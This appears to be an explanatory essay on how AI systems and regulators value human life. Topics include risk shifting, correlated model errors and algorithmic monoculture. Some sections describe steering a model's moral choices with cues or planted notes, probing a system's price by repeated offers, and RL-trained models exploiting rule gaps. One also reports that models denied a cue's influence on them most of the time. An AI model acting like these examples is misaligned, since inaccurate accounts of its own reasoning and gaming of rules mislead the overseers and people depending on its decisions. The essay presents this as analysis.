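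In 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the probable cause was the car's operator, who was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Nobody can say whether California's permit would have prevented the death. Arizona also considered its own rules adequate. Its oversight committee met only twice and had decided that many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety," according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A state may value lives as much as another state does and still reject a rule because it doubts the rule would save any.

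Governments can try to block such moves. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) mentions that some observers see parts of the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the law by relocating themselves or their systems. It also cites studies of the remaining gaps, including an exemption for research.

It is unclear how often people move risks in these ways. In *Redistributing Risk*, Whipple warned that safety rules can transfer a risk from one group to another, but added that nobody knew how common this was and that most rules probably work without conspicuously shifting risk.

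### What AI changes

Nobody appears to have documented a case of someone profiting from differences in how AI systems value human life. People, not software, decided where to send the batteries and the Uber cars. But AI could make opportunities like these easier to find and use.

A system's value of life is easier to discover when anyone can send it offers. Suppose a broker knows only that system B's price for accepting an expected death lies between zero and $20 million. The broker offers $10 million. If the system accepts, the broker tries $5 million, and if it refuses, $15 million. Each answer halves the range, so eight offers narrow it to about $78,000. A language model's answers vary, so the broker would have to repeat each offer several times. The owner could make this harder by limiting how many offers one customer can submit.

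AI can also search for gaps in written rules. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models on American tax law, which runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. One model found an apparently new way to reduce taxes. Safety law is also a large body of rules with exceptions and thresholds, so similar searches may work there.

Some systems may exploit gaps without being told to. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning in regulated settings can learn to exploit gaps in the rules because this raises their score. A routing system that earns points for cutting costs might likewise learn to send hazardous loads wherever the rules are loosest.

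Rules that computers can read may add to the problem. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) uses a model to consider whether companies will move closer to the legal limit when they can check their compliance with such rules more precisely. A company could comply with the coded rule and still keep a risk that is profitable to it and dangerous to others. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

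Companies may also let AI agents negotiate for them. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), language models bargained over the prices of real consumer products, one as the buyer and another as the seller. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research on such negotiations that found large performance differences between models, as well as overspending and unreasonable deals. In the trucking example, a skilled broker might get a weak agent for company A to pay the full $14,000 per load and a weak agent for company B to accept only $2,000. Stronger agents would keep more of the money for their companies, but the people along the roads would face the same risk.

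A company can profit from disagreement between AI systems without moving any risk. Suppose it wants to leave out a safeguard that costs $5 million per life saved, and needs an AI review that supports the decision. It asks five models and submits only the most favorable review. If each model has a 20% chance of supporting the omission, independently of the others, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Models that share training data probably agree more often than independent models would, which would make asking several of them less effective. But the company could also ask one model several times in different words.

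### Nudging a model's choices

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that someone could steer these trade-offs on purpose. The researchers asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, which of two groups they would prefer to save from death. The groups had one to ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. The researchers asked each question without a cue, with a cue favoring one group, and with a matching cue favoring the other. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of the group. Another gave three examples in which the favored group was chosen despite being smaller.

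On average, the cues changed how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points. Repeating the questions without a cue changed the results by only 1.1 points, so chance explains little of the shift. In 44% of the cases where a model initially showed no clear preference, the cues moved it significantly more easily toward one group than the other. An ordinary bias test would have rated those cases neutral.

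Cues had the opposite of their intended effect in about 18% of the statistically significant shifts, but the rate depended heavily on the model. It was 75% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning and close to zero for DeepSeek. Someone trying to manipulate a system would need to know which model it uses, or test the cue first.

Blandfort and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which GPT-5.2, without reasoning, helped with emergency triage after a disaster. It had to choose whether to first treat patients arriving by private ambulance from a residential community or patients arriving on foot from a bus terminal. With no cue, the model chose the ambulance patients 53% of the time. When the prompt added that the chief of emergency medicine preferred to treat the ambulance patients first, the model chose them only 12% of the time. When the prompt said the chief preferred to treat the patients on foot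 first, the model chose them 81% of the time, up from 47%.

Either message therefore helped the patients on foot. Someone who wanted the patients on foot treated first could have inserted a note recommending the ambulance patients, and a reviewer who saw it would have suspected someone who favored the ambulance patients. Blandfort and colleagues describe this kind of manipulation as a possible risk but don't report that anyone has tried it. The pilot tested one model with one type of cue, so other hospitals' systems may react differently.

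The backfiring cue reduced the odds of choosing the ambulance patients by a factor of about eight. Turning odds into an exchange rate between lives requires knowing how the model's choices change with the number of patients in each queue, so this result doesn't mean that the model valued the ambulance patients' lives at one-eighth as much. The researchers suggest combining their method with the one from *Utility Engineering* to measure how far a cue shifts the exchange rate.

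If cues could shift a system's dollar price for a life far enough, a broker would need only one system to make a profit. The broker could use one wording to get the system to accept an expected death for $2 million, and another to get it to pay $14 million to give the same risk back. The system's owner would be $12 million poorer with the same risks as before, and the broker could repeat the trade as often as the system allowed, which would make it a true money pump. Whether this would work is unknown, because the audit tested choices between groups of people, not sums of money.

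Reasoning before answering only partly protects a model from manipulation. In the experiments on saving lives, it weakened the effect of emotional appeals, role-play and the user's stated preferences by about 65%, but it more than tripled the effect of the three examples. The models apparently treated the examples as evidence of what the task required. A manipulator who knew that a system reasoned first could use biased examples instead of an appeal.

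Owners can't rely on asking the model whether a cue affected it. When asked about the significant backfires in the life-saving task and a standard test of social stereotypes, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time. Comparing decisions on the same case with and without the suspect detail is safer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does this for emergency patients by adding facts such as the type of health insurance and checking whether the model changes its rating on a five-level urgency scale.

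## Which differences can be justified

An audit can show that a triage system changes its answer when a patient's age or insurance changes, but not whether the change is wrong. Age, unlike type of insurance, affects how many years of life a treatment can save. Judging a difference between two values of life requires knowing the reason for it and how large a difference that reason can support.

In the lecture *Pricing Lives* (2017), Viscusi lists activities that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of death. They include cycling for ten minutes, driving 150 miles, and spending an hour in a coal mine, where the danger is black lung disease. An agency with a single VSL of $14 million would pay $14 per person to remove any of these risks. But the risks differ in other ways, since the cyclist could perhaps have taken a bus, the miner may have had few other jobs to choose from, and black lung kills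 slowly and long after the exposure.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the single figure "a serious mistake" in *Valuing Life* (2004). Agencies base the VSL on what people will pay to reduce a risk, and people will pay more to reduce some risks than others, so Sunstein thinks the agencies' own theory requires different values for different risks. More controversially, he thinks it also requires different values for different people. *Euthanizing the value of a statistical life* likewise argues that the search for a single number is misguided. *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*, written for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is more doubtful about varying the value by risk. It favours a generic value for a life-year because features of a risk that change the value in a predictable way would be difficult to name.

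### Age and years left

A vaccine may give a child another 80 years, while an operation on an 85-year-old may give five. If a death is bad because of the years it takes away, the child's death is worse. Favoring the young also differs from favoring a race or a sex, because everyone who is old has already had the benefit of being young.

Suppose the older people in a program have 15 years left to live and the younger ones have 40. If each year has the same value, a younger person's death counts 2.7 times as much as an older person's. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an agency uses $400,000 per year for the older group and $200,000 for the younger. An older person's death then counts as $6 million and a younger person's as $8 million, which lowers the ratio to 1.3. Circular A-4 recommends a higher value per year for older people because they face more health risks overall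 and may have savings to spend on safety.

The value people place on reducing their own risk of death isn't proportional to the years they have left. *Policy Challenges of the Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life* (Viscusi, 2010) reports that in wage studies the VSL rises with age and eventually tapers off but doesn't plummet, whereas a value proportional to years left would fall steadily from birth. Governments that have adjusted for age have mostly done so modestly. Canada has used a 25% discount for people over 65. In 2003, the EPA tried a 37% discount, which cut the estimated benefits of one air-pollution plan by more than $13 billion a year. Congress then prohibited funding for analyses that adjusted for age.

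Critics call these adjustments discriminatory. They have a point if what matters is how much people value their remaining time, since a woman of 80 may want her last eight years as much as a man of 30 wants his next fifty.

Counting life-years can also produce very large differences in extreme cases. A drug that gives each patient six more months of life and a vaccine that gives each child 50 more years differ a hundredfold in life-years per person. But this can't justify a hundredfold gap between two systems that both protect residents of all ages.

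### Risks that people choose

A climber who accepts danger for the view seems to have a weaker claim on public money than a child who lives next to a smelter, and many people agree. In Mortimer and Segal's *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* (2008), respondents choosing between health programs tended to favor patients who hadn't contributed to their own illness. Viscusi similarly reports in *The Heterogeneity of the Value of Statistical Life* that people will pay less to protect those they blame for the risk.

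It can be hard to tell whether people freely chose a risk. Viscusi noted in a 2010 review that Black workers and Mexican immigrants in the United States face different job offers from other workers. A low value of a statistical life estimated from their wages may therefore reflect a lack of better jobs rather than less concern for safety, and Viscusi considers it problematic to set different benefits by race or immigrant status. The same problem arises if self-driving cars give less weight to risks to people who break traffic rules, as the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does. A four-year-old who runs into the road has broken a rule, but hasn't accepted the risk in a way that would justify giving the child less protection.

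Official VSLs are already based largely on the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs. If it matters whether people chose a risk, the value should be higher for risks they didn't choose, such as air pollution. Regulators have no standard factor for making this adjustment.

### Cancer, dread and delay

*Dread and latency impacts on a VSL for cancer risk reductions* (McDonald, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) describes cancer as the main exception to a single VSL. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and a death from cancer at twice that. The European Commission recommended a factor of 1.5 for cancer, and EPA proposed the same in 2010. *Assessing Whether There Is a Cancer Premium* (Viscusi, Huber and Bell, 2014) found a smaller premium in an American survey. The present value of preventing a cancer case that begins after ten years was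 $10.85 million, 21% above the median estimate for sudden deaths.

The illness before death is the part of this premium that is easy to defend. McDonald and colleagues found that illness accounts for most of the premium and dread for the rest. Viscusi told Merrefield that the bladder cancer survey set medical costs aside, so its 20% premium didn't include hospital bills. But he pointed out that a fatal accident at work can be painful too, and Sunstein thinks informed people would distinguish cancers that involve long suffering from those that don't. A single premium for every cancer is therefore crude.

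Dread is harder to justify as a reason for valuing lives differently. Sunstein warns of "probability neglect", in which people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and give too little weight to how unlikely it is. The Cato Institute's *Sunstein's Knowledge Problem*, a review of one of his books, connects this to cancer risk. A regulator that simply adopted people's fears might spend too much on rare but frightening hazards. Still, fear is itself unpleasant, and removing a feared chemical may bring relief to thousands of people who would never have become ill. That relief is a benefit, provided the removal does reassure people.

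Cancer's long delay matters too, because most people would pay less to avoid a death 20 years from now than one this year. At the 3% and 7% discount rates that Circular A-4 requires, preventing one death now counts as much as preventing 1.8 or 3.9 deaths 20 years from now. This argument is strongest when a person is comparing dying sooner with dying later, and weaker when the people at risk later haven't yet been born.

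The delay before a cancer death can cancel the premium placed on preventing it. If a regulator doubles the value for cancer and then discounts it over 20 years at 3%, preventing a cancer death is worth only 1.1 times as much as preventing a road death today. An agency that applied the premium without discounting for the delay would overstate the difference.

### Income

Richer people will pay more for safety, but researchers disagree about how much more. *The Value of a Statistical Life* combines studies from around the world and finds an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6, while newer estimates in Viscusi's overview are 1.0 or above. If one group earns ten times as much as another, its VSL would be about three times as high at an elasticity of 0.5 and ten times as high at 1.0.

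Sunstein's argument for taking income into account is most persuasive when the people a rule protects also pay for it. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2013) calls these the "Easy Cases". Suppose poor car buyers would pay $10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, which implies a VSL of $1 million. If the government uses a VSL of $10 million for everyone, it may require a safety feature that removes this risk but costs them $100. They would rather have kept the money, unless they misunderstood the risk. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) works through this case and four others, and finds that the effect of a uniform value on poor people depends on who pays.

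| Policy | Who pays | Likely effect of a uniform value on poor people |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for local safety programs | The government | They gain, unless the money comes from something they need more |
| A car safety rule | Car buyers, rich and poor | They lose |
| A pollution rule | Mostly rich people | They may gain, if they receive enough of the benefits |
| Safety on building sites | Relatively rich customers | The workers gain |
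| A pollution rule | Mostly poor people | They probably lose, unless they receive most of the benefits |

The exception in the last row can be large. Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of $2 billion. Poor people would pay 51% of the cost, or $51 million, and receive 98% of the benefits, officially worth $1.96 billion. If those benefits are all prevented deaths, poor people would value them at a tenth of that, or $196 million, which is still much more than they would pay.

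Opponents object to the whole approach. Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality?* (2023) argues that society has a duty to devote equal resources to protecting each member's life. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* gives the example of a limit on toxins in caviar, which would be stricter than a similar limit on toxins in food for poor people.

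These objections are right about protection that the public pays for. Poor people offer to pay less for safety partly because they need the money for other things, so their low offers don't show that their deaths matter less. An ambulance dispatcher, human or AI, has no reason to consider a caller's income. Income is relevant when people buy protection for themselves, such as an optional airbag. Car braking is a mixed case because the buyer pays for it but pedestrians receive much of the benefit.

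### People who can be identified

Loyalty could justify spending more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent a statistical death, since a community that abandons a person in plain view loses something its members value. The value of a statistical life also doesn't apply to a risk as large as the miner's.

But every statistical death eventually happens to someone. Suppose 10,000 miners have to decide how to use $10 million. They can keep it for a rescue that would save one of them, or spend it on ventilation that would save ten. Since none of them knows who will be in danger, the rescue fund gives each miner a 1 in 10,000 chance of being saved, and the ventilation gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance. They have good reason to choose the ventilation, though they might give up a little safety to know that the others would come to rescue them. Loyalty can justify spending somewhat more per life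 on rescues, but it doesn't determine how much more, and the principle of doing "whatever it takes" could be used to defend a gap of any size.

### Anger at pricing a life

The experiment about Robert and Johnny is often cited as evidence that people refuse to compare lives with money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues gave each of 228 people one of eight versions of the story. In half of the versions, Robert chose between Johnny's $1 million transplant and other hospital needs, which the researchers call a *taboo trade-off*. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old, a *tragic trade-off*. The versions also differed in which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Participants then rated him, and the researchers combined several of the ratings into an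 outrage score from 1 to 7.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* overstates the result when it says that most participants were angry at Robert for even considering the question. The average anger score was only 1.51 when he quickly chose to save Johnny rather than spend the money on the hospital's other needs, and 5.71 when he thought for a long time and chose the hospital. Robert's taking longer to decide made participants angrier about this choice but less angry about his choice between the two boys, which scored 3.18 after long thought and 4.37 after a quick decision.

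The two kinds of story differed in more than the presence of money. The taboo version didn't mention any lives that better equipment or newly recruited doctors would save, so participants were comparing a named child with vague improvements. If the story had said that the money would save 30 other patients, participants might have respected Robert for thinking it over.

Later work suggests that these reactions are less rigid than they look. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked people to think of counterexamples to values they had placed beyond any trade-off, and this had some effect on their answers. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or tragic. A skilled speaker might get people to accept a bad trade-off in the same way, so acceptance doesn't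 prove that the trade-off was right.

The anger is good evidence that people don't want officials to treat a child's life as something to buy or decline, but weak evidence that they would reject a spending limit if they knew whom else the money could save. It also gives officials a bad incentive, because participants were hardest on the administrator who thought carefully and chose the hospital. An official who wants to avoid blame may avoid calculating, or leave the trade-off inside software where few people will look for it.

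### Arguments against a common scale

Some philosophers deny that all values belong on one scale. If they are right, two systems may not need a reason for using different values of life. Suppose a town's hospital system spends up to $400,000 to save a life, and its road system spends up to $12 million. Moving the first $12 million from roads to the hospital would cause one more road death and prevent 30 hospital deaths. If the town has 100,000 residents who all face similar risks, each would accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying on the road in return for a 30 in 100,000 lower chance of dying in the hospital.

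Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They use commodities, but they respect persons and love their friends, and only commodities are properly valued by price. She also objects to estimating the value of life from wages, because a worker may take a dangerous job out of duty to a family, which is a serious criticism of the evidence behind the VSL. Her distinction between ways of valuing could justify different conduct in the two systems, since a nurse owes a patient personal attention that a road engineer can't give to every driver. But it doesn't explain why the town should spend 30 times as much to prevent a death on the road, since personal care, if it affected the budget, would presumably favor the hospital.

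In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. He also thinks some relationships depend on refusing to make such comparisons, so someone who would put a price on a friendship isn't really a friend. Tetlock and colleagues use this idea to explain their participants' anger.

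A town council might be unable to rank saving one more life against building a $3 million library, and still be unable to if the library cost $5 million. It could then reasonably choose either one at either price. This supports a range of acceptable values for a life, but it doesn't justify the gap between the values the town's two systems use. Once money can move between the systems, the council is comparing 30 deaths with one death among the same residents, which it can do without knowing how to value a life against a library.

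In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer argues that each kind of good has its own rule of distribution. Medical care should go to those who need it and votes should be equal, so money shouldn't buy faster treatment or extra votes. Fiske and Tetlock's *Taboo Trade-offs* draws on this idea to explain why some exchanges offend people. In the town, Walzer's view would forbid a rich patient from paying to go ahead of a sicker one. It might also forbid a trucking company from paying poor neighborhoods to accept hazardous loads. But a rule about who gets treatment first doesn't determine how large the hospital's budget should be, and the council still has to divide its money between the hospital and the roads.

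The remaining argument, from democracy, is that each legitimate public may decide how much to give up for safety, so two towns can use different values without either being wrong. Sunstein describes a related view, in which a right to be free from some statistical risk depends on how much a society can afford. This is a good defense of differences between countries as long as each one decides only about risks to its own people, so an American battery maker can't use it to justify lead poisoning in Nigeria.

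It also works poorly within one town. If residents elect a health board and a road board, both answer to the same public. The residents could choose to protect road users more heavily, perhaps because they want everyone to feel safe traveling. But they can't choose a gap they don't know about, and most voters have never seen either figure.

### A test for a defensible difference

A difference between two values of life is defensible if it meets four conditions:

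- Someone responsible for the difference has stated a reason for it.
- The reason applies to the people and risks in question.
- The reason is strong enough to support a gap of that size.
- The owner could tell the people who bear the risk about the difference and the reason for it.

American agencies already have a duty similar to the first condition. Circular A-4 directs them to explain any adjustment for the type of risk, and to disclose when they use different methods in different rules. The last condition rules out a difference that the owner can maintain only while people don't know about it. It doesn't require everyone to be pleased, since Robert might make people angry even with a good explanation.

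The town's 30-fold gap shows how the test works. Suppose the road department says its repairs also save $5 million in travel time for every death they prevent. That leaves $7 million spent on saving the life, which reduces the gap to about 17-fold. The department adds that hospital patients have 15 years left on average, while road users have 40. If the town counts every life-year equally, the gap falls to between six- and sevenfold. A premium for preventing deaths that follow illness would widen it again, because it would justify spending more on patients. The department's reasons are genuine and apply to this case, but they justify only part of the gap.

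Most of the usual reasons support factors well below 100.

| Reason | Comparison | Factor it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | 40 years against 15 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| Cancer | A cancer death against a sudden one | 1.2 to 2 |
| Delay | A death now against one in 20 years | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Income | Ten times the income | About 3 to 10 |
| Chosen risk | An imposed risk against a chosen one | No standard figure |
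| Identified person | A rescue against a statistical death | No standard figure |

These factors rarely all point in the same direction. Cancer usually comes after a delay, for example, so the adjustments for cancer and for delay partly cancel. Suppose one program protects rich young people from cancer that comes without any delay, and another protects poor old people from accidents. Even with each factor at the top of its range, the values placed on a life would differ only about 54-fold (2.7 × 2 × 10), and much of that would come from income, the most contested reason for a difference. A hundredfold gap requires an extreme case, such as comparing six months of remaining life with 50 years, or two countries whose incomes differ a hundredfold.

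In the 1995 survey, the median cost per life-year saved was almost 150 times higher for toxin control than for medicine. Age and delay can't explain this gap, because counting life-years and discounting them already accounts for both. Doubling the value placed on preventing cancer would still leave a gap of more than 70-fold. The medians don't show what regulators were willing to pay, but a regulator that did value life-years this differently would need another justification.

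Two agencies may also differ because they rely on different research. *Value of Statistical Life* finds that average estimates range from $4.3 million to $13.8 million across reviews that each combine many studies, so the highest is 3.2 times the lowest. This range can excuse a threefold gap between independent agencies that each chose a review in good faith, but not between two systems with the same owner, who could use the same review for both.

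### A value that nobody chose

Suppose the town also runs a self-driving shuttle. Engineers adjusted its settings until it stopped getting stuck at crossings, without considering the value of a life. Tests later show that it takes an extra 1 in 500,000 risk of killing a pedestrian to save its six passengers a minute each. At the 2015 official rate, those six minutes are worth $1.33, which implies a value of about $665,000 per life, one-eighteenth of the road system's figure.

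The shuttle fails the test because nobody has given a reason for the difference. "The engineers stopped when it ran smoothly" explains how the value arose, but not why a pedestrian should get less protection from the shuttle than from the road department. Nobody had a number in mind, but that alone isn't a failure, since the hospital administrator didn't need one either.

The town could still try to justify the gap afterwards. It might argue that a more hesitant shuttle would annoy passengers, who would go back to driving their own, more dangerous cars. That reason could apply, but the town would need evidence that passengers do switch. Even if the extra car deaths cancelled half the benefit of greater caution, each net life saved would cost $1.33 million in lost time, and the road system's limit would still be nine times that. If most of the pedestrians are schoolchildren, their age makes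 the gap harder to defend.

The town should also imagine explaining the difference to the children's parents. It could truthfully say that too much caution might put more cars on the road, but it would struggle to explain the remaining ninefold gap. Until it could, it would have grounds to change one of the two values, though this test doesn't show which one is wrong.

The owner of a language model can ask it for the reason, but models are good at producing plausible explanations that may be false. In the audit by Blandfort and colleagues, models usually denied that a cue had affected their choices when it had. A reason counts only if it fits how the system behaves in tests. If a model values the same lives differently in a news article and a school essay, none of the reasons in the table can apply, because no fact about the people at risk has changed.

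Valuing one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, as GPT-4o does, can't be justified either. Americans have higher incomes on average, which would favor them if income counted at all. Japanese people live several years longer on average, but that difference is far too small to justify a factor of ten.

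## Whether AI systems should share one value

The town could make its shuttle and its roads consistent by using the same value of life for both. A national government could set one value for every AI system that trades deaths against money or time. It could also permit a range of values, require owners to disclose the value each system implies, or do nothing.

| Arrangement | Who would set the value | What it would fix | What it would break |
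|---|---|---|---|
| One figure for all systems | A regulator or legislature | Gaps that waste lives or that brokers can exploit | Justified differences, and protection against a mistake in the figure |
| A permitted range, with reasons for leaving it | A regulator sets the range and owners choose within it | The largest gaps, and values that nobody chose | Some waste would remain, and owners might give weak reasons |
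| Disclosure of implied values | Owners, with the public watching | Ignorance of the gaps | Brokers would learn the prices, and no gap would have to close |
| No coordination | Owners, engineers or nobody | Nothing directly, though owners could experiment | Any chance of noticing waste between owners |

### What a common figure would settle

Suppose a government told every carmaker to value a life at $14 million. Two cars could still take very different risks to save an hour if their makers valued passengers' time differently. The government would also have to set values for time, injuries and anything else the cars trade against deaths. And the $14 million figure would be wrong for a hospital with a fixed budget, which needs its own shadow price.

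Leaving the choice to buyers creates a different problem, because they may put their own safety first. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) warns that such people may not buy a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians. Some researchers have proposed an "ethical knob" that lets each passenger choose a setting. But *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) notes that if everyone chose the selfish setting, society might be worse off than if the law required the setting that does the least harm.

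That is a good argument for coordination, but it doesn't settle who should choose the setting. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) argues that neither a moral theory nor majority opinion can decide how a self-driving car should trade safety against travel time. People disagree about the theories and about how to resolve their disagreements.

### Ten systems and one mistake

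The main argument against a shared value of life is that an error in it would affect every system at once. Suppose each of ten AI systems has a 20% chance of using a value that is much too low, and each mistake causes ten extra deaths a year. On average, two systems are wrong, causing 20 extra deaths a year.

If the mistakes are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one system is wrong, a 3% chance that five or more are, and a 1 in 10 million chance that all ten are. If all ten use one figure, there is an 80% chance of no extra deaths and a 20% chance of 100 a year. The average is 20 extra deaths a year in both cases.

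Scattered errors therefore cause as many deaths on average as a common one. Anyone who prefers them has to think that 100 deaths at once are more than five times as bad as 20. They might be, if the deaths overwhelmed hospitals or destroyed trust in every system of the same kind. A common mistake may also last longer. If two hospitals in ten have unusually high death rates, someone may ask why, but if all ten make the same mistake, none stands out. But once someone finds the mistake, correcting one figure fixes all ten systems.

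If the ten systems share a fixed budget, an error they all make may be harmless. An owner who spends the whole budget on the lives that cost least to save will save the same lives whatever the official value is. If the systems' errors differed, some of that money would go to systems where it would save fewer lives.

### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can do harm even if the algorithm is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whichever option the other chooses, yet the two would hire better people overall if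 both used their own evaluators.

Two firms that hire from the same algorithm's ranking can make worse hires overall than if they used independent evaluators, because the firm that chooses second has to take the next name on the same list, with all the same mistakes. An independent evaluator would reassess the remaining candidates. Two charities that each picked one safety project from a shared ranking could have the same problem. The result depends on the algorithm being only slightly more accurate than the evaluators, since the gain from a much more accurate one would outweigh the loss.

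*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the dangers of sharing an algorithm are exaggerated. Critics worry that anyone a shared algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs or hospital beds is fixed, the same number of people end up without one, however many algorithms there are. This doesn't apply to safety checks that use a cutoff, because a dangerous product that passes one company's model may pass every other company's as well.

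They also point out that a single algorithm can combine many others. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged the firms' separate estimates did best, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back. A government that bases its VSL on many studies does something similar. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

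Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a monoculture tries too few options. Suppose cities are choosing between two alarm settings, and the better one has a 20% chance of starting with a run of bad luck that leads whoever sees the results to give it up. If all the cities share one record, there is a 20% chance that nobody uses the better setting again. If five groups of cities keep separate records, the chance that all five give it up is 0.03%. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this for people who always choose what has worked best so far.

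In the meantime, though, about one group in five is using the worse setting, and patients die as a result. The groups benefit from using different settings only if they eventually compare results, and a planned trial might identify the better setting sooner. Experience can show how many deaths each setting prevents and how many calls it requires, but not how many calls a prevented death is worth.

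### How often models fail together

Buying AI systems from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

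In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and checked their verdicts against trusted answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two AI reviewers each missed 8% of dangerous designs and their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.6% of the designs. At 7.7 times that rate, both would miss about 5%, so the second reviewer would catch fewer than half of the designs the first missed.

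Hossain and colleagues use a formula for how many independent judges a group of *n* is worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies it to the ten systems in the earlier example. The value of 0.21 comes from ten judges that Hossain and colleagues built from five open-weight models. The value of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), in which copies of the same model answered forecasting questions. The average is 20 deaths in every row, and the last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far the total tends to be from that average.

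| Errors | Correlation | Effective number of systems | Standard deviation of yearly deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| As in the open-weight judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | 22 |
| As in GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.7 | 31 |
| As in copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 | 34 |
| One shared figure | 1 | 1 | 40 |

If the pattern in these other tasks also holds for values of life, ten systems built on leading models already pose most of the risk that would come from giving them all the same value.

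Some of the shared failure may occur only because certain questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) adjusted for question difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and found that models' excess agreement shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide how similar a group of models is, because any question they all get wrong looks hard. When Hossain and colleagues used the open-weight models to measure difficulty, the correlation among the leading models on their main test hardly changed. For safety, the shared failure matters more than its cause, because a danger that is hard for every model to detect will be missed by all of them.

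Some pairs of models are less likely to fail together than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 among eight other models. An owner who wants independent checks could choose models that differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much space was saved when their responses were compressed together rather than separately. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar ones.

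These tests mostly had right answers, whereas the value of a life is partly a matter of judgment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence on numbers. It tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models' errors. Misjudging a risk is this sort of error. Models' overall rankings of values converge, but the prices they put on an hour differ widely. Without coordination, AI systems could make the same mistakes about risk and still put different values on a life, which would combine the disadvantages of uniformity and variety.

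### Political control of one number

Whoever controls a shared value of life has power over every system that uses it. In The Regulatory Review, Cecot describes how an executive order disbanded the group that estimated the social cost of greenhouse gases for American agencies and withdrew its estimates. If cars, hospitals and factories automatically used an official value of life, a similar order could change millions of decisions at once. A government can also keep the number and stop applying it, as EPA did with fine particles.

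An elected government has a better claim to make such choices than an engineer who was trying to stop a shuttle from getting stuck. People can also challenge a published figure in court, which they can't do with a ratio hidden in software. Cecot accepts that a president may choose a policy that increases deaths, but wants the choice made openly. A law could require public notice and a stated reason before the figure changed, though this would slow needed corrections as well as corrupt changes.

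A single model can centralize power even without an official value of life. In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) criticizes the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini. The department describes the plan as the start of a wider federal effort. If one model drafted most safety rules, they could all contain the same trade-off without any official having chosen it.

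### A permitted range, or disclosure

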